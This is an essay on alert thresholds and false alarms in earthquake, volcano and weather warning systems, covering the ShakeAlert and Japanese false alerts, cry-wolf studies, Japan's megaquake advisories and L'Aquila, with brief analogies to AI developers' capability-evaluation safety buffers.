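The 2019 study gave its system the final magnitude at once, but real systems have to estimate magnitude as an earthquake grows. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) had already calculated how much warning time this leaves. Large and small earthquakes look the same when they begin. During Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011, the official estimate rose as the fault kept breaking, because the system was tracking the earthquake's growth rather than predicting its final size.

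The 2018 study simulated a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts offshore of northern California and ruptures the San Andreas fault southward, toward San Francisco. This is close to the best case for early warning, because the rupture takes more than a minute to reach the city. The simulated system also had no delays.

| Alert threshold in San Francisco | Time when the alert goes out | Magnitude so far | Warning before shaking reaches the threshold |
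|---|---|---|---|
| 2%g | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5%g | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10%g | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20%g | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

An eight-second warning is shorter than the median of nine seconds that Marcou and colleagues cite for people to drop, take cover and hold on. Someone who chooses the 2%g threshold has plenty of time, but will also get alerts for many earthquakes that stop growing. After 20 seconds, this earthquake was more likely to end as a magnitude 7 than to reach magnitude 8. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) sums up the advice from both studies as "better safe than sorry".

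On 24 August 2026, a laboratory in Chengdu, China, issued a false alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan, five seconds after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake began. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that. Waiting two seconds would have prevented the resulting panic. But S-waves travel about 7 km in two seconds, so in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake the same delay would widen the area around the source where people get no warning.

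An alert threshold can be set below the critical level because the estimate may be too low, or because the danger may grow before anyone can respond. An AI developer's safety buffer has to cover both problems, since a capability evaluation can understate what a model can do, and the model may improve before the next test. Seismologists can calculate how large a buffer they need because they have thousands of recordings that show how much shaking varies. AI developers have no comparable record of how far test results differ from a model's real ability.

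### How low to go in practice

In *How low should we alert?*, Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022) used 143 past earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3 to look for the best alert thresholds for the US West Coast. They considered people who want a warning of shaking at MMI 4, 5 or 6, or at levels in between. If ShakeAlert uses the same level as its alert threshold, the alert area is too small even when the magnitude and location are right. Lowering the threshold enlarges the area, so the alert reaches more of the people who need it, along with others who don't.

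The researchers call the extra alerts "precautionary" rather than false. Their best thresholds gave as many correct alerts as possible while limiting most precautionary alerts to places where people would probably still feel shaking. The same thresholds also gave the longest warnings, so in this case there was no trade-off between accuracy and warning time.

The number of extra alerts can be very large, though. *Optimizing earthquake early warning alert distance strategies* (Saunders, Aagaard and colleagues, 2020) studied the magnitude 6.4 earthquake at Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, when 5 million people experienced shaking of MMI 4 or more. Alerting 95% of them would also have sent precautionary alerts to 14 million people who did not need to protect themselves, about three-quarters of all recipients.

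Public complaints have also led officials to change the threshold. After the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes, people in Los Angeles complained that they had felt shaking but received no alert. The city's app had worked as designed, since its threshold was MMI 4, but officials announced the next day that they had lowered it to MMI 3, according to Popular Science. By contrast, when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County in June 2026, people as far away as Oakland wondered why they had received alerts for shaking they barely felt. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explained that the threshold was again the reason.

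California's MyShake app now sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more where the expected shaking is at least MMI 3, according to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*. Emergency text messages require magnitude 5.0 and MMI 4. Japan issues public warnings only for much stronger shaking, at least "lower 5" on a national scale that ends at 7. Minson and colleagues equate the level just below "lower 5" with MMI 6 to 7, so Japan's threshold is close to the damage level. Japan partly makes up for this by warning a whole district if any part of it meets the threshold.

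Google sends earthquake alerts to Android phones even in countries with no national warning system, such as Venezuela (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*). Most studies of early warning leave out the time it takes to deliver alerts to phones. Marcou and colleagues included it when they ran recordings of two earthquakes that struck Türkiye on 6 February 2023 through EPIC. They added the delivery delays that MyShake had measured in California.

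In the first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, EPIC was ready to send an alert after 4.6 seconds, but its magnitude estimate never rose above 6.7. With a threshold of MMI 5, that underestimate would have left 52% of the people who experienced MMI 7 without an alert. Antakya, where shaking reached MMI 9, would have received no alert. A threshold of MMI 3 or 4 would have reached almost everyone at MMI 7 or above and given Antakya about 35 seconds of warning. The lower threshold would have made up for an error in the system as well as for natural scatter.

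Marcou and colleagues conclude that California could raise its app threshold from 3 to 4 without any loss to people who experience damaging shaking in large earthquakes. That fits their results for MMI 7 and above, but they also describe MMI 5 as potentially damaging. In the first earthquake, a threshold of 4 would have missed more than 80% of the people at that level.

Lowering the threshold did not help people close to the source. Near where the first earthquake began, the highest threshold gave slightly longer warnings, because the app delivers alerts faster when it has fewer people to reach. In the second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, there were fewer stations nearby and EPIC needed about ten seconds to get its four triggers. About 30% of alerts to people at MMI 8 or above would have arrived too late, whatever the threshold.

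Better evidence reduces the need for a gap between the trigger and the damage level. The Japanese algorithm PLUM predicts shaking from what nearby stations have already measured, without first estimating a magnitude. *Alert optimization of the PLUM earthquake early warning algorithm* tested it on 22 US earthquakes and found that the best alert threshold was close to the target level, and somewhat lower for strong shaking so that alerts would arrive in time. An AI test that closely matches the dangerous task might likewise justify a smaller safety buffer than one that measures general knowledge of the subject.

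### When instruments fail together

A low threshold leads to precautionary alerts for real earthquakes. Other false alarms come from errors in the warning system, and changing the threshold does little to prevent them.

On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on, and at least one television station reported the earthquake. ShakeAlert had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and its operations team lead, Robert de Groot, called this its first "through and through" false alert, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*.

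Officials first said that at least four stations had detected ground motion, but that they did not know the cause. They apparently thought it more likely that something had shaken the ground than that so many stations were wrong at once. Five members of Congress (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025) wrote to the USGS to ask why several stations would report shaking when there was none.

In January 2026, USGS reported in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* that bad readings from five stations had caused the false alert. Three of the stations were affected by a single fault in the communications between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. ShakeAlert has safeguards against signals like these, but they did not prevent the alert.

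EPIC requires four stations because a single instrument often triggers falsely, but four should very rarely do so at the same time. This is true only if the stations fail independently. Suppose each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger in any given minute. If the failures are independent, four particular stations would all trigger falsely in the same minute about once in two million years. If three of them share a link that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each minute of causing false triggers at all three, all four would trigger falsely together about once in two years.

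These odds are invented, but they show why the number of stations was misleading. The five bad readings in Nevada had only three separate causes. A rule that counted stations on the same link as one would have given a count of three, one short of the four the system needed. Such a rule would also delay some real alerts, particularly where stations are sparse, as in the second Türkiye earthquake.

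Errors can also go unnoticed because they happen to help. ShakeAlert delivered about five million phone alerts during a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* found that a spurious early trigger from one station had, by luck, kept the estimated location accurate. Engineers who examined only false alarms would have missed that fault.

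Japan's false alarm on 16 October 2026 had a shared cause at a later stage of the warning process. The Japan Meteorological Agency warned much of northern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, with shaking up to the highest level on the national scale, and cancelled the warning eight minutes later. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the real earthquake was a magnitude 6.9 off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The strongest shaking in Japan was level 1, but the warning disrupted trains.

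News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that the agency found two faults. A programming defect let the system use one location for an earthquake when calculating its magnitude and another when calculating its shaking. Human error during an update also let the magnitude calculation include distant earthquake sources that it should have excluded. More stations would not have prevented the false alert, because their data would have gone through the same faulty calculation.

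A separate check on the result might have caught the error. The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). Software could hold back any estimate above that until a second method confirms it, though this could delay the warning for a real giant earthquake whose size the system had overestimated. AI developers can repeat the flaw in the four-station rule if they run several capability evaluations through the same software. A bug that stops the model from using its tools could lower every score, and five reassuring results would then provide little more evidence than one.

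## What false alarms do to credibility

A false alarm does immediate harm, and it may do more later if people ignore the next warning. Fear of this cry-wolf effect is a common reason for setting alert thresholds high. The apparent size of the effect depends on whether you measure trust in the forecaster, what people say they will do next time, or what they actually do. For example, someone who distrusts the weather service may still take shelter when a siren sounds.

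Most of the evidence is about weather warnings. People get them often enough for researchers to compare those who have had many false alarms with those who have had few, whereas a volcano may go decades between alerts.

### False alarms in the laboratory

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) and *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describe the same controlled test. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so the cost-loss ratio was 20%. A computer recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the group.

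The table covers the groups that saw this advice without the probability behind it. The last column compares how often they followed the advice with how often a control group made the same decisions without any advice. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights without a warning, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
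|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 1.10 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 0.99 |

Among the 354 participants analysed, trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance did not follow the same pattern. The groups with the fewest false alarms took the advice no more often than the control group would have done by chance. LeClerc suggests that missed warnings had begun to discourage people from following the advice, which is plausible given that the computer failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

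Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, a change a forecaster might realistically make, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But the false alarm ratio differed little between groups and was above half even in the group where it was lowest, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a service that was nearly always right. It also can't separate the effect of fewer false alarms from the effect of more missed warnings, because each change of threshold altered both.

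In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had 240 students play 100 rounds of a similar game. In each round a player could lose 100 tokens, with a probability that varied between rounds and averaged 50%. Half the players could pay 75 tokens to avoid the risk, which was worthwhile only when the probability of a loss was above 75%. These players usually did best by not paying, so following a recommendation to pay meant breaking a habit.

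In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds that players would follow a recommendation to do something unusual by roughly 9%, or about 5% when they could see the probability. Practice raised those odds, so compliance did not collapse. Wrong forecasts did not make players less likely to follow advice to carry on as usual. Bolton and Katok infer that people who lose faith in a forecast fall back on what they would have done without it. If so, false alarms do the most damage to warnings that call for unusual action, such as leaving home or halting the release of an AI model.

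### Tornadoes, hurricanes and sirens

The strongest evidence of harm outside the laboratory comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false alarm ratio. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in that ratio went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

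That effect is large, but Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and only inferred that people had stopped taking shelter. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. They also found that warning time mattered about as much as false alarms, so forecasters could not expect to save lives just by trading one for the other. Simmons nevertheless saw merit in the higher threshold that American forecasters had adopted, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

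Survey results are less consistent. In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that people in the south-eastern United States overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings and had little idea of the false alarm ratio in their own county. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action, but those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. By contrast, Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, although they too misjudged the local ratio.

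If people do not know how often their warnings are false, a conscious loss of trust is unlikely to explain the deaths that Simmons and Sutter counted. But surveys depend on people remembering and admitting what they did, so they could easily miss a small change in behaviour.

The type of hazard may matter too. LeClerc cites hurricane research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would do so again. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment is easy to recognise as a near miss, whereas a siren set off by a fault gives people no evidence that the danger was real. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, Washington, where dam-failure sirens repeatedly went off by mistake. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, and nobody joined him. This is worrying, but it does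 not show a decline in response unless people had gone there for the earlier alarms.

Overall, the weather evidence points to a moderate cry-wolf effect, but it does not support the idea that a few false alarms will make people stop listening.

### Mammoth Lakes after the 1982 notice

The best-known volcanic case is Mammoth Lakes, a California ski resort at the edge of a large caldera. In May 1982, after two years of strong earthquakes and rising ground, the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three alert levels at the time. Many residents learned of it from the *Los Angeles Times* before officials told them.

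No eruption came. House prices fell, and local businesses blamed the agency, which some people called the "US Guessing Society". The county built a second road out of the town in case of an eruption, but named it the Mammoth Scenic Loop to avoid putting off visitors.

In *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* (1990), the economists Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer found that the notices had reduced investment and homeowners' estimates of their houses' value, but not the number of visitors. The country was also in recession in 1982, so the notice was not the only possible cause of the town's troubles.

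Mammoth Lakes shows that even a low-level alert can cause a lot of anger, especially when people hear about it from a newspaper. It provides no evidence that residents would have ignored a later evacuation order, because the volcano never made one necessary. The same is true of Guadeloupe, where resentment over the 1976 evacuation lasted for decades.

### Japan's first megaquake advisory

Nearly every alert in Japan's Nankai Trough warning scheme is bound to look false. The trough is an undersea trench along the country's southern coast where earthquakes of magnitude 8 or 9 occur. After a government report concluded that no one could reliably predict them, officials decided to tell the public when a large earthquake nearby had made a giant one more likely than usual. The scheme has had two grades of alert since 2019. Under the lower one, the megaquake advisory, officials ask people to carry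 on with daily life for a week while checking their emergency preparations.

The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first megaquake advisory for the Nankai Trough on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. Government guidelines put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week of such an event at about 0.4%. The usual estimate for the trough is 70–80% over 30 years, or about 0.1% a week on average, so the danger was around four times normal but still very small. Even after 100 such advisories, there would be a two-in-three chance that no giant earthquake had followed any of them within a week.

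The response went well beyond checking supplies. Yamaguchi (2024), in *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion. What does it mean?*, reports that the government told 707 municipalities to review their plans, and the prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia. Some towns closed their beaches during one of the year's busiest holiday weeks. The resort of Shirahama shut its outdoor hot springs and cancelled its fireworks, and hotels in Matsuyama received hundreds of cancellations. Shoppers emptied shelves even in Tokyo, outside the danger area. Experts were asking people to be prepared and still live normally, and one man said he did not know how to do both.

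Newsday (2024) reported that the week of Japan's megaquake alert ended with no sign of unusual activity, although officials warned that a giant earthquake could still strike at any time. The geologist Dengler (2024), in *Japan’s megaquake alert is over*, asked how often the agency could issue such alerts before people stopped paying attention.

*2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, by Ohtani and Hayashi, has a rare baseline for answering this, a public survey about these advisories from July 2023, before any had been issued. They repeated the survey online on 20–22 August 2024, a few days after the week of caution ended. The table gives their results for 2,800 people in seven prefectures, excluding Tokyo.

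| | July 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the advisory well or had heard what it was | 45% | 77% |
| Thought it meant at least a 50% chance of a giant earthquake within a week | 62% | 30% |
| Had stored drinking water | 53% | 65% |
| Had stored food | 42% | 52% |
| Had an emergency bag ready | 37% | 47% |

People seem to have understood the advisory better after living through one. But the 2024 survey left out anyone who had not heard of the advisory, which makes awareness look higher than it was. The deadly Noto earthquake of January 2024 may also explain some of the extra food and water.

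The change in perceived probability is doubtful as well. A University of Tokyo survey during the week of caution found that 30% of people in the danger area expected a large earthquake, and another 45% expected a smaller one. Ohtani and Hayashi suspect hindsight bias. By the time they asked, people knew that nothing had happened and may have misremembered how worried they had been.

### What people intended and what they did

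In August 2024, 47% of respondents had followed the news on television. About a quarter had checked their supplies or emergency bag, 19% had talked to their family about what to do, and 15% had bought food or fuel. Only about 5% had secured their furniture or moved to a safer place to sleep, although the government recommends both. A quarter had done nothing.

A year earlier, nearly 60% had said they would check their emergency bag, talk to their family or stock up on supplies if they faced an 80% chance of a giant earthquake. Far fewer actually did so, but the real chance was 0.4%, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between what people say they will do and what they do. The gap is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask only about intentions.

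Ohtani and Hayashi also asked what people would do next time if an advisory stated the probability. At any probability, fewer people than in 2023 planned to take most of the listed actions. The exception was checking an emergency bag, which more people planned to do. The share who would do nothing fell by nearly ten percentage points when the stated probability was low.

This could be a cry-wolf effect after a single advisory, or people could have become more realistic about what they would actually do. The survey can't distinguish the two. It showed no general rejection of the advisories, since 74% wanted them to continue and only 5% wanted them to stop. Ohtani and Hayashi point out that many of those in favour may have suffered no inconvenience. They call for a fuller account of the losses to tourism, because hotel owners in Shirahama, for example, might well have answered differently.

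### Two more advisories in the north

Since December 2022, a separate scheme has covered Japan's northern Pacific coast. When an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strikes along the Japan and Kuril trenches, officials issue an advisory asking people to be ready for a larger one for about a week. The idea came from 2011, when a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami.

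The first northern advisory followed a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 8 December 2025, and the second followed a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026. No giant earthquake followed either advisory. The city of Rikuzentakata surveyed residents after each advisory, and *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026) reports the results. For the second survey, the city contacted 1,000 adults, and 47% replied.

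The share who had known about the advisory before it came out rose from 39% to 57.5%, and 90% thought the advisories were still needed. During the April advisory, 34% checked their emergency supplies, 30% checked where to evacuate, 25% stayed ready to flee at once, and 31% took no action. The city opened a voluntary shelter, which 83% of respondents considered necessary, but only six people used it on the first night.

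Two uneventful advisories had clearly not destroyed public support. The 31% is harder to interpret, because 菅野 gives no matching figure for December, so we can't tell whether inaction was rising. People who answer a survey about earthquakes are also probably more interested in them than their neighbours. The head of the city's disaster office, Yoshio Nakamura, expects people to get used to the advisories if they keep passing uneventfully. He is watching whether people form a habit of checking their supplies or of doing nothing.

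On 25 June 2026 another strong earthquake struck off the same coast. KSL's *Powerful 7.2-magnitude earthquake strikes off northern Japan. No tsunami warning* reports that the agency raised the magnitude from 6.9 to 7.2. After a further earthquake on 28 June, *日本岩手县近海发生6.1级地震* (李 and 梁, 2026) reported that the agency had also asked people to watch for strong earthquakes for about a week.

This does not appear to have been a third formal advisory. At the end of August, 菅野 described April's as the second and mentioned no later one. The June earthquake probably didn't qualify because the rule uses moment magnitude, not the agency's standard measure, and the US Geological Survey put it at 6.9. But appeals for a week of vigilance must sound much alike to residents, so any loss of credibility may come from all of them together, not only from the formal advisories.

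### Credibility and the evacuation threshold

If lost credibility leads more people to stay behind, an evacuation saves fewer lives. Suppose false alarms raise U, the share of people still in the danger area at the eruption, from 0.2 to 0.6, and F, the share who would die if nobody left, is 0.125. The table uses the Vesuvius costs and shows the effect on E, the share an evacuation would save, which is (1 − U) × F.

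| | U = 0.2 | U = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lives saved per 100,000 residents if the volcano erupts | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Action threshold if every resident bears the cost | 10% | 20% |
| Action threshold if only those who leave bear it | 8% | 8% |

Halving E doubles the action threshold only if an evacuation costs the same however many people obey. If those who stay keep earning as usual, the cost and the number of lives saved are both proportional to the number who leave, so the factor (1 − U) cancels and the threshold remains at 8%. The threshold is probably between 8% and 16%, because closed shops and schools would impose some costs on those who stay. Under any of these cost assumptions, the loss of credibility would mean 5,000 more deaths per 100,000 residents.

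This calculation takes credibility as given. An official may also want to count the harm that today's false alarm does to the response next time. Let K be that future harm per resident, and let M be the equivalent harm from a missed warning, which can also cost trust. Acting costs C, plus K if no eruption follows. Not acting costs L + M if the volcano does erupt. Evacuation is then worthwhile when

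P > (C + K)/(L + K + M)

With the Vesuvius values of €8,000 for C and €80,000 for L, if a false alarm does €2,000 of damage to trust (K) and a missed warning does none (M), the threshold rises from 10% to 12.2%. If M is €18,000, the threshold stays at 10%. Anyone who raises a 10% threshold to protect credibility is therefore assuming that a missed warning does less than nine times as much damage to trust as a false alarm.

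Nobody has measured K or M for a volcano, but missed warnings clearly matter. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought tornado warnings were less accurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would take shelter. Los Angeles lowered its earthquake alert threshold in 2019 because people had complained about a missing alert.

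### What might limit the damage

Publishing probabilities has the best experimental support. In LeClerc's salting game, adding the probability to advice given at the 20% threshold raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. It helped more than raising the threshold to 30%. Bolton and Katok found a larger difference. When paying to avoid the loss was the better choice, players paid 88% of the time if they saw only the probability, 62% if they saw only a recommendation, and 82% if they saw both. Recommendations worked slightly better when the right choice was to carry on as usual, so giving both is a sensible compromise.

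Giving people the probability is less certain to work for rare disasters. In an earlier version of LeClerc's game, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was barely high enough, players who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. A 0.4% chance of a giant earthquake seems even easier to dismiss. An agency could instead say that the danger is four times higher than normal, but LeClerc notes that in medicine such comparisons can make people too cautious.

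People may not take in the stated probability. In August 2024 the Japanese agency and the press said repeatedly that the chance was about one in several hundred, yet three-quarters of people in the danger area expected some kind of earthquake. Ohtani and Hayashi think these people may have changed their minds only because the week was uneventful.

Explaining how a warning works seems to help little. In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok told some players exactly how the computer compared the cost with the average loss. This made little difference to how often they followed bare recommendations, but showing them the probability did make a difference.

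Another remedy is to explain a particular false alarm afterwards, but there is less evidence on this. LeClerc cites a study of warning systems for drivers, which found that people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. The US Geological Survey published what had gone wrong after the false ShakeAlert warning of December 2025, but that does not show whether trust recovered.

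AI developers would find it harder than volcanologists do to explain a false alarm. An evacuation doesn't stop an eruption, so everyone can see afterwards whether the alarm was false. If a developer adds safeguards to a model and no one misuses it, the safeguards may have worked or there may never have been any danger, so outsiders could easily mistake a successful precaution for a false alarm.

Asking people to take cheaper precautions should reduce resentment, since they lose less when nothing happens. The cry-wolf effect in Bolton and Katok's game was stronger when avoiding the loss cost 75 tokens than when it cost 25. However, at the lower cost the unusual recommendation was to take the risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cheaper protection. Japan's government already asks for little in its advisories, and much of the expense in 2024 came from towns and travellers who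 did more than it had asked.

Clearer wording might prevent some of that. Ohtani and Hayashi would replace "megaquake caution" with something like "strengthen earthquake preparations", and tell people to prepare as much as they can without disrupting daily life. They acknowledge that no one has tested this. More vivid messages may not help. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, a field experiment with real weather warnings, found that describing the likely damage changed behaviour no more than describing the weather alone. People responded more strongly when the warning came closer to the event, but later warnings leave less time to get to safety.

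## Who sets the level and who must act on it

A warning that people believe still fails if nobody has the job of acting on it. At Nevado del Ruiz in 1985, there was a hazard map and a timely alert, but the authorities did not evacuate Armero. Fearnley, Winson and Pallister partly blame technical terms for this, but plainer wording would not have settled who had to order an evacuation, or at what point.

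In most countries, volcanologists assess the danger and officials decide how to respond. Alert levels complicate this division of labor because scientists often set them, but officials treat a change of level as a signal to act. Volcanologists disagree about whether this makes setting the level a political decision.

### The case for taking levels away from scientists

The volcanologist Papale argued in 2017 that scientists who raise a volcano's alert level set off the actions tied to that level, even where the official scale doesn't mention them. Volcanoes do not change in steps, so the line between level 2 and level 3 doesn't mark a physical change. It matters only because people act differently on either side of it, for example by closing a crater or evacuating a town. Many level definitions also use words like "slight" and "moderate" without numbers, so scientists have to interpret them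 during a crisis and face the consequences.

Papale thinks scientists should publish probabilities and officials should decide which ones call for action. In a 2014 exercise for Campi Flegrei, scientists calculated each day the probability that magma was causing the unrest and the probability of an eruption within a week. Officials could decide to close tourist areas at one probability, reduce fuel stocks at a higher one and evacuate at a still higher one. They could call these steps alert levels, since Papale's objection is to scientists setting them. He makes exceptions for aviation and for volcanoes with few people nearby, where precautions cost too little to justify an elaborate procedure.

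A good reason to separate the roles is to stop people from counting the harm of a false alarm twice. Suppose scientists believe the chance of an eruption is 12%, and officials have decided to evacuate at 10%. If the scientists report 6% because they worry about a false alarm, nobody leaves, even though the officials already allowed for false alarms when they chose 10%. Some of New Zealand's scientists did something like this when they voted on alert levels.

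But a probability can trigger an evacuation just as an alert level can. Once officials have announced that they will evacuate at 10%, scientists who raise their estimate from 9% to 11% know that an evacuation will follow. They also have to choose the area, the period and the size of eruption that the number refers to, and none of those choices is purely scientific. There are practical obstacles too. Papale acknowledges that few observatories employ statisticians and that many governments rotate officials too quickly for them to learn to work with the scientists.

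### The case for deciding together

Fearnley and Beaven reply that scientists can't keep to pure science when they have to explain it to people who must act on it. US Geological Survey policy is to base alert levels on science alone, but Fearnley had found in interviews that its scientists also weigh the social consequences. One senior scientist in Hawaii complained that the system made people think about alert levels instead of the science.

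An alert counts as a formal warning under US disaster law, and several users said this discouraged observatories from issuing one until they were more certain. The users would have preferred uncertain information to none. In 2004, one Forest Service employee was frustrated that people were debating the wording of a statement when the service only needed to know that something had changed. Telephone calls were quicker, partly because they did not count as official warnings.

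Scientists meant the levels as a summary of what the volcano was doing, but users took them as a measure of urgency and adjusted their staffing to match. A pilot used to Alaska's colour code once flew to Hawaii while Kīlauea was at Orange, expecting an ash warning or a diversion. The pilot got neither, because the volcano was erupting with so little ash that only low flights close to it were restricted.

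Fearnley and Beaven agree with Papale that scientists should not make non-scientific decisions by themselves. They want scientists and officials to discuss those decisions openly, so that each side understands what the other knows and needs. If scientists will consider the cost of an evacuation anyway, emergency managers should at least be able to see this and object. Formally separating the two roles could leave the same judgements in place and make them harder to find.

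They did not compare outcomes, so their evidence doesn't show that joint discussion leads to earlier or more accurate warnings. They also acknowledge that people who work in or with a public-service agency are likely to see an observatory's role as public service. Joint decisions can also blur responsibility. If a committee of scientists and officials keeps the level low and people die, each group can blame the other, the scientists by saying the officials feared the cost and the officials by saying the scientists thought the danger was small.

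Both sides leave evacuation decisions to officials and want scientists and officials to work together long before a crisis. They disagree about whether the expected reaction to a warning should influence what scientists say about the volcano. Papale's argument that it should not is the better one, provided that officials have helped choose the question. Scientists can ask emergency managers whether they need a probability for the next day or the next month, then calculate it without considering which answer would be convenient.

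### Who decides in four countries

The first two columns of the table describe how four countries divide the work on volcano alerts. The last column is inferred from that division and does not state each country's law.

| | Who sets the level | Who decides what to do | Who is likely to be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The observatory's scientist in charge, usually by consensus of the staff | Emergency managers, land managers and aviation authorities | Scientists for the alert, officials for the response |
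| Italy | The national Department of Civil Protection, usually with advice from a scientific commission | Civil protection authorities | The department, and possibly its advisers |
| Japan | The Japan Meteorological Agency | The agency's level specifies the action, and local governments respond | The agency, for both the assessment and the recommended action |
| Indonesia | The national volcano centre | Civil authorities, on recommendations from scientists that can include evacuation | Scientists as well as officials |

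Italy's formal arrangement comes closest to what Papale wants, because officials set the level, but he thinks scientific advisers are still drawn into weighing social and economic consequences. Japan's arrangement is the furthest from what he wants. Residents don't have to work out what a level means for them, but the agency has to judge both what the volcano is doing and what residents should do.

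At Mexico's Popocatépetl volcano, emergency managers use seven alert levels, while the public sees only green, yellow and red. This lets officials prepare in stages without asking residents to follow every change.

An AI developer often fills every role in the table. If the same company tests a model, sets the threshold and decides on the release, outsiders can't easily tell whether a low estimate of danger reflects the evidence or the company's wish to avoid a delay.

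### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes became more frequent around the Italian city of L'Aquila in January 2009. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) describes how a local laboratory technician named Giuliani then began issuing unofficial predictions based on radon gas, at least two of which were false alarms. Government scientists replied, correctly, that nobody had a proven way to predict earthquakes and that a large one remained unlikely, but people were still worried.

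On 31 March the Department of Civil Protection brought its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, to L'Aquila for a meeting. In a wiretapped call beforehand, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that the meeting was "more of a media operation" meant to reassure the public. The commission concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure sign of a large one. But before the meeting the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, had wrongly told the press that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy.

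Late on 5 April a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. People in the area often spend the night outdoors after a tremor, but Vincenzo Vittorini remembered the official reassurances and persuaded his family to stay in their apartment. A few hours later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter.

According to Jordan, scientists could have known a week earlier that a large earthquake was perhaps 100 times more likely than usual. The chance was still below about 1%, so an alarm would almost certainly have been false. He argues that Giuliani's predictions drew the authorities into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake was coming. The authorities could not know, but many people took their answer to mean no.

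An approximate probability would have left residents with a choice. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake on a given night was 1 in 1,000, and someone in an old building had a 1 in 50 chance of dying if it struck. If a life is worth €800,000, as in the Vesuvius calculation, avoiding that risk is worth €16 a night. At those odds, some families would reasonably have stayed in bed and others would have slept in the car.

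### What the courts decided

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk badly and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. Many scientists abroad mistakenly thought Italy was punishing their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake. The sentences were two years longer than the prosecutor had requested, according to Physics World, and the judge criticised the defendants for going along uncritically with Bertolaso's media operation.

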